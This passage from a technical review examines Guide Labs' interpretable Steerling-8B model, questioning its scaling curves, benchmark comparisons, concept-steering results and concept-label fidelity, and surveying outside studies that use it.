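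The remaining 12% may also matter more than its size suggests. When Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a residual, its loss stayed well above normal. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%; guessing would give 25%. But Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, since a model may need the residual to learn well and depend on it less afterwards.

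Another problem is that the same h could be split into concepts in many ways, because the model has 134,928 concept directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions and many of them must overlap. The module outputs the split it has learned to produce. Madsen and colleagues say that their design avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction, but directions can be distinct and still overlap.

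### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the penalty from adding the concept module grows with model size. They trained four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models, diffusion models, and a version of each with the module. For each family, they set four compute budgets, trained models of several sizes at each, and fitted curves to the results. They conclude that the penalty is small and stays fixed as models get larger.

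The module's share of the parameters should shrink as models get larger. For a fixed list of concepts, the module grows in proportion to the width of the residual stream, while the transformer grows in proportion to the number of layers times the square of the width. The module makes up about 89% of all parameters when the transformer has 10 million, but 4% in Steerling.

But the same fact distorts the curves, because the smallest concept models use much of their compute on an oversized module. This makes their losses unusually high, so the improvement from small to large looks steeper than it should. For each model family, the table gives the fitted exponent and the loss the family would approach with unlimited resources. A more negative exponent means loss falls faster with compute. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

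| Family | Exponent | Limiting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Taken literally, these numbers imply that concept models improve faster and end up about 0.7 better. That is hard to believe, since a large enough ordinary transformer could compute whatever a concept model computes. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the oversized modules. If so, the curves cannot show that the performance gap between the two kinds of model stays fixed either. Even a constant difference between exponents would not keep the gap fixed, because a difference of 0.010 changes the ratio between the two losses by about 7% for every thousandfold increase in compute. Madsen and colleagues do not say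 how much extra compute a concept model needs to match an ordinary one, which is the measure that matters most to developers.

The study's compute budgets also span only a factor of 17 for ordinary models and 31 for concept models, not the three orders of magnitude mentioned in its abstract. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget for concept models. The curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is fairly close, given that Steerling's training data and schedule differed from those of the small models, but there is no ordinary model of that size to compare it with.

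Madsen and colleagues say that the concepts also become more interpretable with scale, because all four of their measures improved with compute. The most informative measure is how well the concepts' names match their directions, and Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5 on it. The concept loss is harder to interpret because it averages over all 33,732 labels, and a typical passage in their test of the labelling model received only about eight. A model that assigned every label the same tiny probability would therefore have a loss of about 0.002, the value they report for Steerling. Guide Labs offers better evidence that Steerling can detect its concepts. Given one passage with a concept and one without, Steerling gives the higher score to the one with the concept about 96% of the time.

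### Benchmarks without a twin

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Madsen and colleagues estimate that those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without the two maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 64.0% |
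| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 76.9% |

Steerling beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of the maths tests, and Madsen and colleagues had added mathematical text to the last part of its training. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling trailed similar models by a wider gap, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks while five such models averaged 45.4%.

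These comparisons are weak evidence of how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in their data, age and design. Some of Steerling's weaknesses had other causes. For example, its training schedule hid too many tokens at once, which lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by roughly a quarter from its peak before later training reversed the drop. Isolating the effect of the concepts would require training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues do not report such a model. Outsiders would have difficulty training one, because the package Guide Labs released can run Steerling but does not include the training code.

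The closest thing to a matched control is in an earlier post by the company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) compared models with and without the module at three sizes in each of two families, using the same data. Average benchmark scores were nearly the same throughout training. This is better evidence than the fitted curves that the module does little harm to performance. However, the models in that post had no residual, and leaving out the residual hurt performance in the later experiment. The company has not explained the difference.

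### Which concepts, but not how

The concept module reads only the output of the last layer. Like a Backpack, it can therefore show what raised a word's logit, but not how the 32 layers before it produced that output.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not make every neuron and attention head understandable. They provide two other kinds of trace, but neither shows what individual neurons or heads do. They use gradients to estimate which words in the prompt mattered, and they find training passages similar to the output, without claiming that those passages caused it.

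Named concepts should at least make the model easier to control, since strengthening a concept should make the model write about it. Madsen and colleagues tried this near the end of the main training run by adding a concept's direction to the later layers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept's presence in the text scored 1.07, compared with 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt instead. But the writing quality was much worse, at 0.97 versus 1.59. Many less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them.

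The problem was that the model had not been trained on such changes. After Madsen and colleagues trained it to respond to them, the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Placing a concept on the path to the output was therefore not enough to ensure that changing the concept would reliably control the output.

### Assessments from outside the company

Nearly all of these results come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in them. In June 2026, it introduced Clarity, a product that gives users access to Steerling.

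Outside researchers have started to use Steerling, but they have not yet tested its main claims. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (February 2026) examined how worked examples in a prompt made the model more overconfident when answering health questions. It reports that the contributions of general reasoning and procedural concepts changed most, and those of medical concepts less. This is a plausible use of the concept contributions, but the study assumed the concept labels were correct.

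*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used Steerling's option to override concept activations, along with methods for an ordinary model, and concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors. However, it describes all 33,732 of Steerling's concepts as medical, whereas Madsen and colleagues classify only 8% of them under medicine.

*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is wrong, because each active concept adds a known amount to the logits. A more serious concern is that a concept could affect the output but also carry information that its label leaves out. To check for this, an outside group would need to test what else can be predicted from the named concepts' activations.
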